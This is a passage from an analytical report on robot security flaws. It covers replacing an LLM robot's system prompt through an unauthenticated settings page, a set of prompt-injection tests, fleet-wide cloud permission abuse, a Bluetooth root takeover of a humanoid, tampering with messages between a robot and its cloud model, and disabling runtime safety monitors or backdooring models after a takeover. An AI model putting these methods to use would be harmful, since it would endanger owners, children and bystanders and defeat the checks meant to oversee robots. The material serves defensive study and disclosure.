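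The study used a Reachy Mini Lite, a limbless desktop robot with a camera, microphones, a speaker and a motorised head. Akingbola and colleagues call it a consumer robot and worry about care homes and schools, but its makers aim it at developers. Hugging Face's *Reachy Mini* describes the robot as made for "hackers and AI builders", calls the Lite the developer version, and says that buyers need two to three hours to assemble the kit.

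### How the robot, the computer and the cloud fit together

A host computer, connected by USB, does the computing for the Lite. One program on the host, the daemon, runs the motors, reads the sensors and makes safety checks, according to Seeed Studio's *Core Concepts & Architecture*. Another, the conversation app, sends speech from the microphones to a language model on a cloud server and plays the reply through the speaker. The model can also call tools. Pollen Robotics' *Reachy Mini Conversation App*, the maker's guide, lists tools for turning the head, dancing, showing an emotion and taking a picture.

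The model's standing instructions, or system prompt, come from a text file on the host. This file is the main part of what the app calls a personality. When the owner selects a new personality, the app closes its session with the cloud model and opens another with the new instructions. Owners can write and select personalities on a web page that the host serves, but only if they enable the page when starting the app.

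In the version that Akingbola and colleagues tested, turning on the settings page exposed it to any device that could reach the host over the network, and the software behind it did not check who sent requests. The daemon on the same host accepted connections only from the host itself, so the developers could have restricted the page in the same way.

The robot depends on the cloud by default, though Akingbola and colleagues describe this dependence as mandatory. Papp (2026) describes a way to run the conversation entirely on local hardware in *Reachy Mini Desktop Robot Gets All-local, Conversational AI*. Running it locally would not have closed the gap, because the settings page runs on the host wherever the model is.

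### Replacing the instructions

Write the model's output as

f(s, c)

where s is the standing instructions and c is the conversation so far. A prompt injection leaves s alone and looks for a c that makes the model break s. Developers train models to give s more weight than c, so the attacker starts at a disadvantage.

Changing the settings replaces s with the attacker's text, s′, which is then protected by the same training that protected s. The output becomes f(s′, c), and an innocent question from the owner is enough to produce the behaviour the attacker wanted.

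Some refusals would survive the settings attack. A model trained never to help make explosives may refuse even when its standing instructions tell it to help. Akingbola and colleagues argue that a model's resistance in conversation has no bearing on this attack. They are right about who gets to write the instructions, but they overstate how far the model will then follow them. Still, many harmful instructions look harmless, and a robot could steer an elderly owner towards a fraudulent phone line without saying anything a model would recognise as dangerous.

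### What the two tests found

The group wrote 11 prompt injections by hand and typed them to the model. The messages claimed a false identity, asked for the standing instructions, or tried to trigger tools without permission, get around safety limits, or plant false memories. By the group's count, none succeeded.

One attack nearly succeeded when the model accepted a false claim that the speaker was an administrator and saved it to the robot's long-term memory. Akingbola and colleagues count this as a failed attack because nothing unauthorised followed in that session, which leaves open how the saved claim would affect later sessions.

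Eleven failed attempts are weak evidence that the model is robust, as the group acknowledges. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the rate for Qwen in the sorting study by Samarakoon and colleagues, 11 independent attempts would still all fail 57% of the time. Other robots have done worse, including the humanoid in the Chaos Computer Club talk.

The group ran the settings attack once from the host computer and once from another device on the same network. Each time, they saved a new personality and switched the robot to it in under two seconds, without a password. The robot answered in French after the first attack and in Spanish after the second, but nothing alerted the operator. The new personality survived a restart of the app, although in the study's introduction the group claims this only for the attack from the host.

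| | Prompt injection | Settings change |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker must be | In conversation with the robot | On the same network, or running a program on the host |
| Password needed | No | No |
| Successes | 0 of 11 | 2 of 2 |
| What the attacker asked for | Mostly things the model should refuse | Replies in another language |
| How long the effect can last | Usually one conversation | Beyond a restart |

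These success rates are not directly comparable because the two tests involved different behaviours. The robot might well have spoken French if asked. A fairer test would have used both routes to request the same forbidden behaviour. The experiment does show that a stranger could replace the robot's instructions without first getting past the model.

The study shows this for one robot and one version of the app, running on Windows, a setup the maker's guide calls experimental. That exact version is no longer in the app's public code history, so other researchers can repeat the attack only on a similar version.

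### Who could do it, and who would notice

A house guest, a student on a campus network or a visitor to a care home might be able to attack. Some routers, and most company and guest networks, stop wireless devices from contacting one another, which would block these attackers. A malicious program or browser extension on the host would not need the network. Akingbola and colleagues did not test the full attack from the internet.

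They did find a weaker attack that starts further from the robot. A malicious web page opened in a browser on the same network could save a new personality on the host without the visitor clicking on anything, but it could not make the robot switch to that personality.

A household would quickly notice if its robot started speaking Spanish. A subtler change could go unnoticed for much longer, since the transcript would show only ordinary questions and a robot following its instructions. The planted file would remain on the host, so anyone who compared it with the owner's version would find the change, but they could not tell from the file alone who made it.

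### Where the score of 6.5 comes from

Akingbola and colleagues rated the flaw 6.5 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used standard for the severity of software flaws. An analyst rates a flaw on eight metrics, and *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists the number for each rating.

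| Metric | Rating | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Adjacent | 0.62 | The attacker must be on the local network |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 | The attack needs no special preparation |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 | The interface asks for no login |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 | The owner does not have to do anything |
| Scope | Unchanged | (selects the formula) | The damage stays within the robot's own system |
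| Confidentiality | None | 0 | The attacker reads no protected data |
| Integrity | High | 0.56 | The attacker can replace all the instructions |
| Availability | None | 0 | The robot keeps working |

The first four values measure how easy the attack is, and the last three measure its impact:

ease = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.835

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0.56)(1 − 0)) = 3.595

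The sum is 6.43, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as medium.

Small judgements can change the score considerably. The settings interface also gave callers a list of the installed personalities, which the group considered too minor to score. Rating that as a low loss of confidentiality would raise the score from 6.5 to 7.1, which counts as high. If the attacker could see through the robot's camera, the loss of confidentiality would be high and the score would be 8.1. The 6.5 is a fair rating of what the group demonstrated, but an intruder who gained more access could do more damage.

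The web page attack also scores 6.5, even though it only leaves an unused file on the host. An attacker can launch it from anywhere, which raises one factor in the score from 0.62 to 0.85. But somebody has to open the page, which lowers another factor from 0.85 to 0.62, so the product stays the same.

No one has published an explanation of the formula's constants, which mathematicians fitted to experts' severity ratings of real software flaws. Mell and colleagues found that the scores were on average 0.13 points from a scale consistent with the judgements of 12 experts who help maintain the system. The formula therefore matches those experts' opinions well, but by design the base score doesn't account for where a device is used.

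A flaw gets the same CVSS base score whether the robot is in a developer's office or at a patient's bedside. None of the eight metrics covers whether the machine can move or whether the people around it trust what it tells them. A camera affects the score only if the attacker can get data from it. A robot arm holding a knife would also score 6.5 if its flaw had the same eight ratings. Version 4.0 added a supplementary rating for safety, according to The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023).

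### Spying, persuasion and movement

Akingbola and colleagues argue that an attacker could use the robot's camera and microphone to monitor the people around it, or use its voice to manipulate them, but they did not test either attack.

To spy, an attacker would probably need more than new instructions. The tool that takes pictures sends them to a vision model, not to the attacker, who would still need a way to get the images out. Such access is plausible, since Boero (2026) reported in *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé* that a toy robot called Eiliko exposed its users' conversations.

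Manipulation would be easier, because the attacker already controls what the robot is told to say. The group cites 2003 work by the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, which found that people trust physical agents differently from digital ones. But the Derby tests provide no evidence of how often people would follow the robot's bad advice, because nobody in them had to decide whether to believe it.

The group also reported no movement under an attacker's control. Rewritten instructions could presumably make the model turn the head or start a dance, since it already has tools for both. The daemon's safety checks would still apply, and a limbless desktop robot can do little physical damage.

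The Wireless model, which has its own computer and Wi-Fi, may be more exposed. In *Testing Reachy Mini*, Geerling says he could send the robot commands from anywhere on a home network and wished it had at least a basic login. OSV's *CVE-2026-55419* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that the daemon accepted network connections by default and let strangers upload files. Version 1.8.2 fixed the upload flaw. The Derby group found that the daemon on its own host did not accept connections from the network, so exposure seems to vary with the version or set-up.

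### Missing logins in other robot software

Akingbola and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub to see whether other developers had made the same mistake. They looked for robot projects that combined a language model with Gradio, FastAPI or Streamlit, three toolkits for building web interfaces. Of the 59 repositories they examined, 12 were genuine applications, and one of those was no longer accessible when they tried to check its code.

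Ten of the remaining 11 applications let callers change something without logging in, and the other was open because of its toolkit's default settings. One application passed Bluetooth commands to motors without requiring a login, and another let any caller shut down a receptionist robot.

These were hobby and student projects, so the result is not an estimate for commercial robots. A missing login is also less serious if strangers cannot reach the interface. Gradio and FastAPI accept connections only from the same computer unless the developer changes a setting, whereas Streamlit is open to the network by default. None of the three adds a login by default, so an application has one only if its developer adds it.

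More established software has had the same problem. The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw in LeRobot, the robotics library whose shared demonstrations Bühler and Schutera discussed. The flaw, rated 9.3 for severity, let attackers run code of their choice through a channel that required no login.

IOActive (2026), a security company, describes an assessment of three consumer robots. None had the encryption, authentication or secure defaults that the company had recommended in 2017. One was a powered exoskeleton that accepted 177 Bluetooth commands without authentication, including motor controls, from up to 70 metres away. Missing authentication is a much more direct physical danger on a machine strapped to somebody's body than on a talking desktop robot.

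### Closing the interface

Akingbola and colleagues reported the flaw privately to Pollen Robotics before submitting their study. They first recommend authentication, in which the app would give the owner's browser a secret token and refuse any change sent without it. They also recommend that the app accept connections only from the host unless the owner deliberately opens it to the network, and that it check which website a request comes from.

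They released sample code for the token and website checks but did not report testing it against the attack. The table shows the intended effect of each main remedy.

| Remedy | Another device on the network | A program on the host | A malicious web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Blocks it | Blocks it unless the program steals the token | Blocks it |
| Local connections only | Blocks it | No effect | Blocks it unless the page is open on the host |
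| Network isolation | Blocks it | No effect | Blocks it unless the page is open on the host |
| Visible notice of changes | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it |

Owners can isolate the network without waiting for the manufacturer. In IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the security researcher Víctor Mayoral-Vilches similarly suggests connecting Unitree robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. Owners of a Reachy Mini Lite, though, would have to isolate the host computer, which they may also use for everyday work.

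A notice of changes would make a hidden attack visible, especially if it included the network address of the device that made them. The notice has to come from software outside the language model, because an attacker could instruct the model not to mention the change.

The group also proposes storing a digital fingerprint of each personality file at installation, which would reveal direct edits to the file. In the Derby attack, however, the app itself wrote the new file at the attacker's request. If the app automatically fingerprinted every file it saved, the attacker's file would also pass the check.

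Owners who never change the personality may already have another option, a mode in Pollen Robotics' guide that locks the app to one personality and disables the editing controls. The company presents it as a way to make copies of the app with a fixed character, and the Derby group did not report testing whether it stops the attack.

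## API abuse across a fleet: Shark vacuums and Energize Lab robots

The settings page in the Derby study gave a stranger control of one robot's instructions. Many home robots receive commands from a cloud service that the manufacturer runs for all its customers, so one mistake in the service's permissions can expose every connected robot. Two disclosures in 2026 involved such services, one for Shark's robot vacuums and the other for a talking toy made by Energize Lab.

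### One certificate, many vacuums

A connected Shark vacuum receives commands through the cloud platform Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS keeps a separate record for each vacuum, and Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares this record to a private inbox. Each vacuum proves its identity with a digital certificate.

A researcher who publishes as tokay0 bought a Shark vacuum, took it apart and copied its certificate. The certificate should have given access only to that vacuum's messages. But SharkNinja, the manufacturer, had given it such broad permissions that anyone holding it could read the messages of other Shark vacuums in the same AWS region (one of 39 isolated groups of Amazon data centres) and send them commands. The vacuums ran those commands with little checking.

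Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that tokay0 tested the attack only on vacuums he had bought. With the certificate from one, he took control of another model and watched live video from its camera. According to CyberInsider, he also steered a vacuum remotely and found home maps and unencrypted Wi-Fi passwords on the machines he tested.

tokay0 also monitored one region of the fleet for 24 hours and saw 1,517,605 serial numbers. Of those vacuums, 673,816 (44%) gave a reply linked to the command feature. Tom's Hardware describes these as replies to a probe, while Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) says tokay0 watched the vacuums communicate with the cloud. Both say he did not test or compromise them individually.

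The attack on a second vacuum is evidence from real hardware. The claim that it would have worked on hundreds of thousands more is an inference, though a fairly strong one, because those vacuums used the same service and appeared to support the same feature. CyberInsider's suggestion that millions may have been vulnerable goes beyond the count of 673,816. The total could well be higher, since tokay0 watched only one region, but he called the exact number "difficult to estimate".

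### Who is calling, and which robot they may command

*Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes Edwin Shuttleworth, a tester at the security company Finite State, who attributes the flaw to a confusion between authentication and authorisation. Authentication establishes who is calling, while authorisation determines what that caller may do, in this case which robot they may command.

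Suppose Ana and Ben each own a vacuum, and each vacuum has its own certificate. A cloud service should apply the rule

accept(c, r) = valid(c) ∧ permitted(c, r)

where c is the certificate that the caller presents and r is the robot they want to command. The Shark service checked that the certificate was valid, but its permissions covered far too many robots. The table shows the difference.

| Request | Authentication only | Authentication and authorisation |
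|---|---|---|
| Ana's certificate, command to Ana's vacuum | Accepted | Accepted |
| Ana's certificate, command to Ben's vacuum | Accepted | Refused |
| No valid certificate, command to Ben's vacuum | Refused | Refused |
| Stolen copy of Ana's certificate, command to Ana's vacuum | Accepted | Accepted |

If somebody steals Ana's certificate, authorisation limits the thief to Ana's vacuum. It also stops Ana from using her own valid certificate to control Ben's vacuum. A login, which the Reachy Mini interface lacked, would not have solved this problem, because the attacker already had credentials that the service recognised.

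Ben could not have protected his vacuum by securing his own certificate, because Ana's certificate had the excessive permissions. CyberInsider reports that another Shark vacuum, running older firmware, had stricter permissions, so an attacker could not have used its certificate to command other vacuums. But those permissions would not necessarily have protected it from commands sent with another vacuum's certificate.

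Shuttleworth recommends checking that each device has a unique identity and that this identity can reach only the device's own resources. A manufacturer can test this restriction with two robots by trying to command one with the other's certificate and confirming that the service refuses. tokay0 did essentially this, and SharkNinja could have done it before selling the vacuums.

Other manufacturers have made similar mistakes. Fortune (2026) describes how the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer a DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted a token meant to prove that he owned that one machine. The servers accepted it as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Unitree also had to add a missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, according to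 Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

### What Azdoufal reached at Energize Lab

Azdoufal later investigated Eiliko, a miniature robot that chats and responds to touch, and The Verge published the findings in October 2026. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that Azdoufal could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the entire active fleet, or about 190 per robot.

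The service had also used the conversations to build profiles of its users that included their ages, jobs, relationships and personality traits. More than 31,000 profiles belonged to children. One adult's profile recorded that she felt isolated and had difficulty trusting her family, information that would be useful to a fraudster.

The Verge checked the claim with a new robot. Its journalist, identified as Sean Hollister in LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026), asked the robot whether it ever passed on what it heard, and it replied that his secrets were safe. Azdoufal had a full transcript of the ten-minute conversation within minutes.

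Azdoufal then remotely changed the robot's memory and the way its language model responded. The robot called Hollister by the wrong name, claimed that Hollister's parents had died in a car accident, and insisted that the Earth was flat even when Hollister cited a teacher. In a later test, it gave sexually explicit and coercive commands.

The altered robot kept some safeguards. It still warned against getting into a stranger's car and avoided endorsing a false claim about vaccines. This supports the idea, which the Derby study did not test, that changing a robot's instructions does not remove everything its model learned in training. But the later test shows that owners should not rely much on the safeguards that remain.

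Azdoufal said that an attacker could make similar changes across the whole fleet at once. The only demonstration of control that TechSpot describes was on the reporter's robot, so the fleet-wide attack is an inference, as it is for Shark. Access to conversations is better established, because Azdoufal could search the database and the transcript of Hollister's conversation confirmed that the database included a robot bought for the test.

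A service can expose a customer's robot to other customers if it never checks who is making a request, or if it checks but grants too much access. Energize Lab's service had at least one fault of the first kind. TechSpot reports that it kept photographs of children and short audio recordings at publicly accessible web addresses, so anyone with an address could open the file without an account. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposed conversations.

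### One credential and a distant attacker

An attacker using the Shark flaw needed physical access to one vacuum, but could simply buy it. After copying its certificate, the attacker could target other vacuums from anywhere on the internet, but only those in the same region as the first. CyberInsider notes that the attacker also had to know or guess a target's serial number, though this was not much of an obstacle because tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in a day.

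The regional limit reduced the damage, since an attacker would have needed a separate certificate for each region. Manufacturers could limit damage deliberately by dividing their customers into smaller, isolated groups. This would not fix the permission error, but one stolen credential would reach fewer robots.

Owners would have had little chance of noticing an intruder, because the commands came through the vacuum's normal cloud service with a certificate that the service accepted. An owner who noticed the vacuum moving at three in the morning could easily blame its schedule, and someone watching through the camera might leave no sign.

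SharkNinja could have detected the attack much more easily than its customers could. An ordinary vacuum has no obvious reason to send commands to another, so even one such message should raise an alarm. However, the service permitted these messages, so an alarm that looked only for failed logins would have missed them. Vacuum Wars reports no public evidence that attackers exploited the flaw against customers, but this is weak reassurance because customers would rarely have had evidence to report.

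The same applies to Eiliko. Hollister knew that Azdoufal was changing the robot, and Azdoufal made the changes obvious on purpose. A child might not report a robot whose advice gradually got worse, and a parent who examined the toy could not tell whether somebody had read its conversations on a server.

### Counting harm across a fleet

Neither machine is physically dangerous in the way that a robot arm holding a knife is. A robot vacuum might trip someone, while an Eiliko can do harm mainly through what it says. But severity on one machine is only part of the consequence. A rough estimate for the fleet is

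H = N × q × h

where N is the number of robots the attacker can reach, q is the share on which the attack works, and h is the average harm on each of those robots.

A low risk on each robot does not imply a low risk across a fleet. Suppose an attacker starts 673,816 vacuums during the night and one in 100,000, an invented rate, causes someone to fall. The attack would be expected to cause about seven falls. A product tester who examined one vacuum would miss this risk, and an attack on that vacuum alone would hardly seem worth preventing.

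The CVSS base score would not reflect this either, because none of its metrics counts affected machines. According to Tom's Hardware, tokay0 says SharkNinja played down the flaw's severity and questioned whether it needed an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

Privacy violations increase less directly with the size of the fleet, because one person could not watch hundreds of thousands of cameras. Text is easier to exploit at scale, as Azdoufal showed by searching the Eiliko database for "suicide" and finding passages in which users asked about death. Someone with that access could pick out vulnerable people and then change only their robots.

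Control of a vacuum also gives an attacker access to the home's Wi-Fi network. The attacker might then be able to reach an interface like the Reachy Mini's, which strangers can reach only from the local network. Nobody demonstrated this combination, but it suggests that restricting an interface to local access protects it less in a home with an insecure vacuum.

### Repair on the company's servers

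SharkNinja told Tom's Hardware on 21 July that it had "completely addressed" the vulnerability. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that tokay0 recorded it as patched on 20 July. The company fixed it in the cloud, so owners did not have to install anything.

Tightening the permissions in the cloud protects even owners who never install updates, which is a major advantage over a firmware update. If the repair had required new software on each vacuum, and 30% of those 673,816 machines had never received it, about 202,000 would have remained exposed. Revoking the certificate that tokay0 copied would not have been enough, because an attacker could have taken another from any vacuum with the same permissions.

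The drawback is that owners have to wait for the company to fix the flaw. According to Tom's Hardware, tokay0 reported it on 1 March, and SharkNinja acknowledged the report on 12 March. In early July the company promised to provide a completion date by 10 July, but it did not. On 13 July tokay0 published the findings without the exploit code. The fix came a week later, 141 days after the report. The publicity may have hurried the company, although it was already working towards a date. DJI, by comparison, fixed the Romo flaw within weeks.

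During those months, owners could follow Malwarebytes' advice and disconnect the vacuum from Wi-Fi, but they would lose its remote features. CyberInsider also suggested installing the latest firmware, but that could not correct permissions on SharkNinja's servers. Some manufacturers may respond by making vacuums that work entirely offline. This would remove the shared point of attack, but manufacturers could no longer repair every machine at once.

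Fixing the cloud may also leave weaknesses in the robots. Shuttleworth describes the Shark attack as a chain: poor hardware protection let an attacker extract a vacuum's certificate, the cloud accepted it for other vacuums, and those vacuums ran dangerous commands. Correcting the cloud permissions breaks the chain but does not change how a vacuum protects its certificate or handles commands. If SharkNinja made another permission error, or an intruder took over its cloud account, those weaknesses could be exploited again.

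Energize Lab could similarly protect all 68,000 robots by fixing the access controls on its servers. It would then need to look for unauthorised changes to the robots' memories and instructions, since the fix would not undo them. It also could not retrieve any conversations that somebody had already copied.

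## Network attacks: a humanoid and a robot dog

An attacker could break into vacuums from anywhere on the internet through SharkNinja's cloud service. Robots also have their own wireless links, which an attacker can use from nearby. In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two attacks on the Unitree G1 EDU, a humanoid robot weighing about 41 kg. Each gave him full control of the Locomotion PC, the computer that runs the robot's movement.

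### From Bluetooth range to full control

The owner of a Unitree G1 EDU humanoid uses a phone app to send the robot its Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth. A secret key is meant to keep strangers from using this feature. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes how Laflamme obtained the key.

The robot would send the key in encrypted form to any nearby device, without the pairing step in which two Bluetooth devices normally agree to connect. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the key, but it did so for anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking whether that account owned the robot. Laflamme could then use the set-up feature, where a memory error let him run code as root, the user with unrestricted control of the computer.

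The attack works only if three conditions hold:

takeover = N ∧ K ∧ E

N means the attacker is within Bluetooth range, K means they have the robot's key, and E means the robot's software contains the memory error. Somebody in the next room might be close enough. Accounts were free, so getting the key was no obstacle for most of 2026.

The public catalogue of software flaws lists this attack as CVE-2026-76640. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, an entry in a security company's database, describes it as needing no pairing or credentials, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), from the Spanish national cybersecurity agency, has the same wording. Laflamme did need a credential, although anyone could get one. Neither entry mentions the cloud service, so an owner who reads only these entries won't learn that Unitree has since closed part of the route.

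Laflamme's other attack works over the robot's local network, without Bluetooth or the cloud. Someone on that network could take over the same computer without a login, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026). Laskov (2026) explains in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* that the attacker would connect by Ethernet cable or through the robot's own Wi-Fi network.

The Bluetooth case is partly API abuse, since the missing ownership check is the same kind of mistake as SharkNinja's. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, it still counts as a network attack because the attacker first gets in through the Bluetooth link. But the fix that stopped the attack was made to the cloud interface. Stronger Bluetooth encryption would not have helped while the service gave the key to people who did not own the robot.

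### What Unitree fixed and what Laflamme checked

Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, about two months after Laflamme reported the problem. Laflamme said the check stops the exact attack he demonstrated. The Hacker News reports that an attacker now needs either an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. Anyone who collected keys before July may still be able to use them, unless those keys have changed. The check also does not stop a dishonest employee whose account is properly linked to the robot.

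When Laflamme published the attacks on 27 August, nobody had confirmed a firmware version that fixed the robot itself. In December, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that Unitree had released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. It said the update reportedly blocks the attack chain, but that Laflamme had not checked it. The firmware matters most for the local-network attack, because that attack never used the cloud service and the ownership check doesn't affect it.

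In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed an earlier flaw in the Bluetooth set-up feature that affected two of Unitree's robot dogs and two of its humanoids, including the G1, as IEEE Robotics and Automation Society reported. Owners who updated their robots after that disclosure could reasonably have thought the feature was safe.

### Could it spread from robot to robot?

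A compromised G1 can use its Bluetooth radio to attack other G1s within range. Both disclosures describe their attacks as wormable, meaning they could spread this way without further help from the attacker. Laflamme tested this on two robots in one room.

That test shows that one robot can compromise another, which is more than a theoretical claim. It does not show an outbreak. At least three robots would be needed to see whether a robot that caught the attack from another robot passes it on, although the code would presumably be the same. Whether an outbreak grows depends on

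R = k × p

where k is the number of vulnerable robots that come within range of a compromised one, and p is the chance that the attack works on each. If R stays above 1, each compromised robot produces more than one other on average, and the attack spreads until it runs out of robots. In a warehouse where k is 10 and p is 0.3, both invented figures, R would be 3. For a university with a single G1, k is zero.

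The cloud fix should have reduced p sharply, since the attacker needs a separate key for every robot. An organisation that links all its robots to one account would be more exposed, because someone who stole that account could get all the keys.

### Why checks on the same computer fail

*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme as saying that an intruder could, among other things, spy through the camera and microphone, tamper with movement and switch off collision detection. He inferred this from the access he gained, and the inference is reasonable because software on the computer he accessed controls all of these functions.

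He also mentions replacing the robot's AI models or planting a backdoor in them. An attacker could then poison a model after delivery, without compromising the supply chain. A check on the model file at installation would miss the change.

Collision detection is one example of a runtime monitor, a separate check that can block or stop an action while the robot is working. A simple monitor follows the rule

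m = u if g(x, u) = 1; otherwise m = stop

Here u is the movement that the planner or VLA proposes, x is the current sensor data, g is the safety check, and m is the order that reaches the motors. If the monitor runs on the Locomotion PC, somebody with root access can replace g with a check that always returns 1. They can also give g false sensor data, or skip it and send orders directly to the motors, so making its rules stricter would not help.

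AuthGuard-R's authority gate would fail in the same way if it ran on the compromised computer, because an intruder with root access could delete it.

Limits that don't depend on the captured computer may survive.

| Limit | After a takeover of the main computer |
|---|---|
| Collision detection on that computer | The attacker can switch it off |
| Stop button in a phone app | The attacker can make the robot ignore it |
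| Torque limit inside a motor's own controller | Works unless the main computer can change it |
| Switch that cuts power to the motors directly | Works, but a legged robot may fall |
| Mechanical stop that limits how far a joint can turn | Works |

A torque limit caps how hard a robot can push. The steady force at the hand is

F = τ / r

where τ is the torque at the joint and r is the distance from the joint to the hand. If a motor controller allows no more than 20 newton-metres and the hand is half a metre away, the joint can push with at most 40 newtons, about the weight of a 4 kg bag. A fast-moving arm can still hit harder than that because of its momentum. And no joint limit protects a person from 41 kg of robot falling on them.

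Separate hardware helps only if an intruder who controls the main computer can't alter it or take it over. Many controllers accept new settings or firmware from the main computer, so an intruder might raise the torque limit before moving the arm. A separate safety computer could also be compromised if it shares a password with the main one.

Restarting the robot may not remove an intruder either. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) describes a flaw in Unitree's Go2 robot dog that let an attacker on the same network install code and assign it to a button on the controller. The assignment survived restarts, and the code ran as root when the operator pressed the button. Because the robot would misbehave in response to the operator's own command, a controller fault would seem more likely than an attack.

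The owner of a G1 might not notice an attack until the robot moved strangely, because the attacker can be out of sight and, with root access, can alter the robot's logs. Unitree's servers are a better place to look for past Bluetooth attacks. If the company kept records of key requests, it could search them for users who requested keys for robots they did not own.

### The robot dog with an open control page

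Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (July 2026) listed three flaws that three Spanish researchers had found in version 5.5.0 of the robot's app.

The most direct flaw is that anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could reach its administration page and control interface without logging in. They could watch its cameras, steer it, manage its sensors and send operational commands, including the emergency stop. This is effectively API abuse, although it is classed here as a network attack. The attacker has to get onto the Wi-Fi first, so a strong password might be the only barrier.

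Another flaw lets someone with a modified version of the app connect to the robot without disconnecting or alerting the real operator. The intruder can then watch the live video and partly control the robot. A security team could send the robot to check a building without knowing that an intruder was also watching the video.

The remaining flaw allows a conventional network attack. The link between operator and robot has no cryptographic protection against altered or forged messages, so an attacker on the local network can get between the two. The attacker can then disconnect the operator's controller, send their own messages and keep the operator from regaining control.

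Many remotely operated machines have a safeguard for lost connections, which stops the machine if

t − t_last > T

where t is the time now, t_last is when the last command arrived, and T is the longest gap allowed. This works when the radio fails. It doesn't help with a lockout if the robot accepts anybody's commands, because each message from the attacker resets the timer. A robot walking at 1.5 metres per second would cover 90 metres in the minute that its operator spent trying to reconnect.

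The lockout also weakens the emergency stop. INCIBE lists the stop command among those available through the open interface, so an attacker could halt the robot at a bad moment. A locked-out operator who relies on the same connection may be unable to send the command. A physical switch on the robot would still work if it were wired to cut power to the motors, but someone would have to approach a moving machine to press it.

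The operator would notice a lockout immediately, but might mistake it for interference or a flat controller battery. A second session is much harder to detect. The robot could show the operator how many sessions are active, which would expose an intruder unless the intruder could alter the display.

INCIBE's advisory describes what an attacker can do but reports no trials, distances or injuries. The evidence that an attacker can access the controls is strong, because the agency coordinated the disclosure and the flaws have public entries. Any claim about what a hijacked Vision 60 would do to people nearby is still an inference.

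### No published fix for the Vision 60

INCIBE's advisory states that "no solution has been reported". INCIBE's catalogue entry for the open-access flaw repeats that statement but tags a link as "patch", although the link leads back to the advisory and not to a patch. On 4 December 2026, more than four months later, Modern Robotics & A.I. still listed the flaws as unfixed. Ghost Robotics may have given its customers a fix privately, but no public source reports one.

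The US cybersecurity agency CISA added to the same entry that it knew of no exploitation and that attackers could not easily automate the attack. CISA made that assessment about four hours after the entry appeared, so the assessment is weak evidence of what has happened since.

INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) had already covered three other flaws in the robot, one of them critical. ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025) gives the critical flaw a score of 9.8 and notes that people can connect to the robot remotely by 4G as well as Wi-Fi. The 2026 flaws require an attacker nearby, but a similar mistake in the mobile connection could expose the robot to attackers much further away.

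The CVSS severity scores again reflect little of what an attacker can do with a robot. Under version 4.0, the hidden second session on the Vision 60 and the Bluetooth takeover of the G1 both score 7.7, with identical ratings on every metric. Yet INCIBE describes the second session as giving partial control, while Laflamme's attack gives unlimited rights over the computer that controls the humanoid's movement. INCIBE also left version 4.0's supplementary safety rating undefined for the open-access flaw.

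### Between a robot and its cloud model

An attacker can also leave the robot's computer alone and interfere with its conversation with a language model in the cloud. Suppose the robot sends a report o, the model f reads it, and the order a = f(o) comes back. An attacker between the two can alter the report or the order:

altered report: the robot carries out f(o′)

altered order: the robot carries out a′, whatever f(o) was

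When an attacker alters a report, the model still makes the decision and its safety training still applies, but it relies on a false description of the room. If the attacker removes a child from that description, even a careful model may tell the robot to drive forward. An altered order bypasses the model, so its training and reasoning have no effect.

Shaikh, Varol and Virkki (2025), in *From Prompts to Motors*, demonstrated both on a vacuum robot connected to a cloud language model. Huang, V B and colleagues give an example of the altered order in which the model sends an order to stop cleaning and the attacker replaces it, before it reaches the motors, with an order to continue. Gong and colleagues add that the attacker could also falsify the feedback to the user, so the owner might read that the vacuum had stopped while it was still running.

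Liu and colleagues classify this experiment as both interception and the manipulation of API messages. Both categories apply, because the attacker breaks into a link and the attack succeeds because the robot runs a well-formed command without checking where it came from.

The two kinds of tampering leave different traces.

| | Altered report | Altered order |
|---|---|---|
| What the cloud service records | A false report and a sensible answer | A true report and a safe answer |
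| What the robot receives | The model's real order | The attacker's order |
| Where a check could catch it | At the cloud service, before the model reads the report | On the robot, before the motors move |

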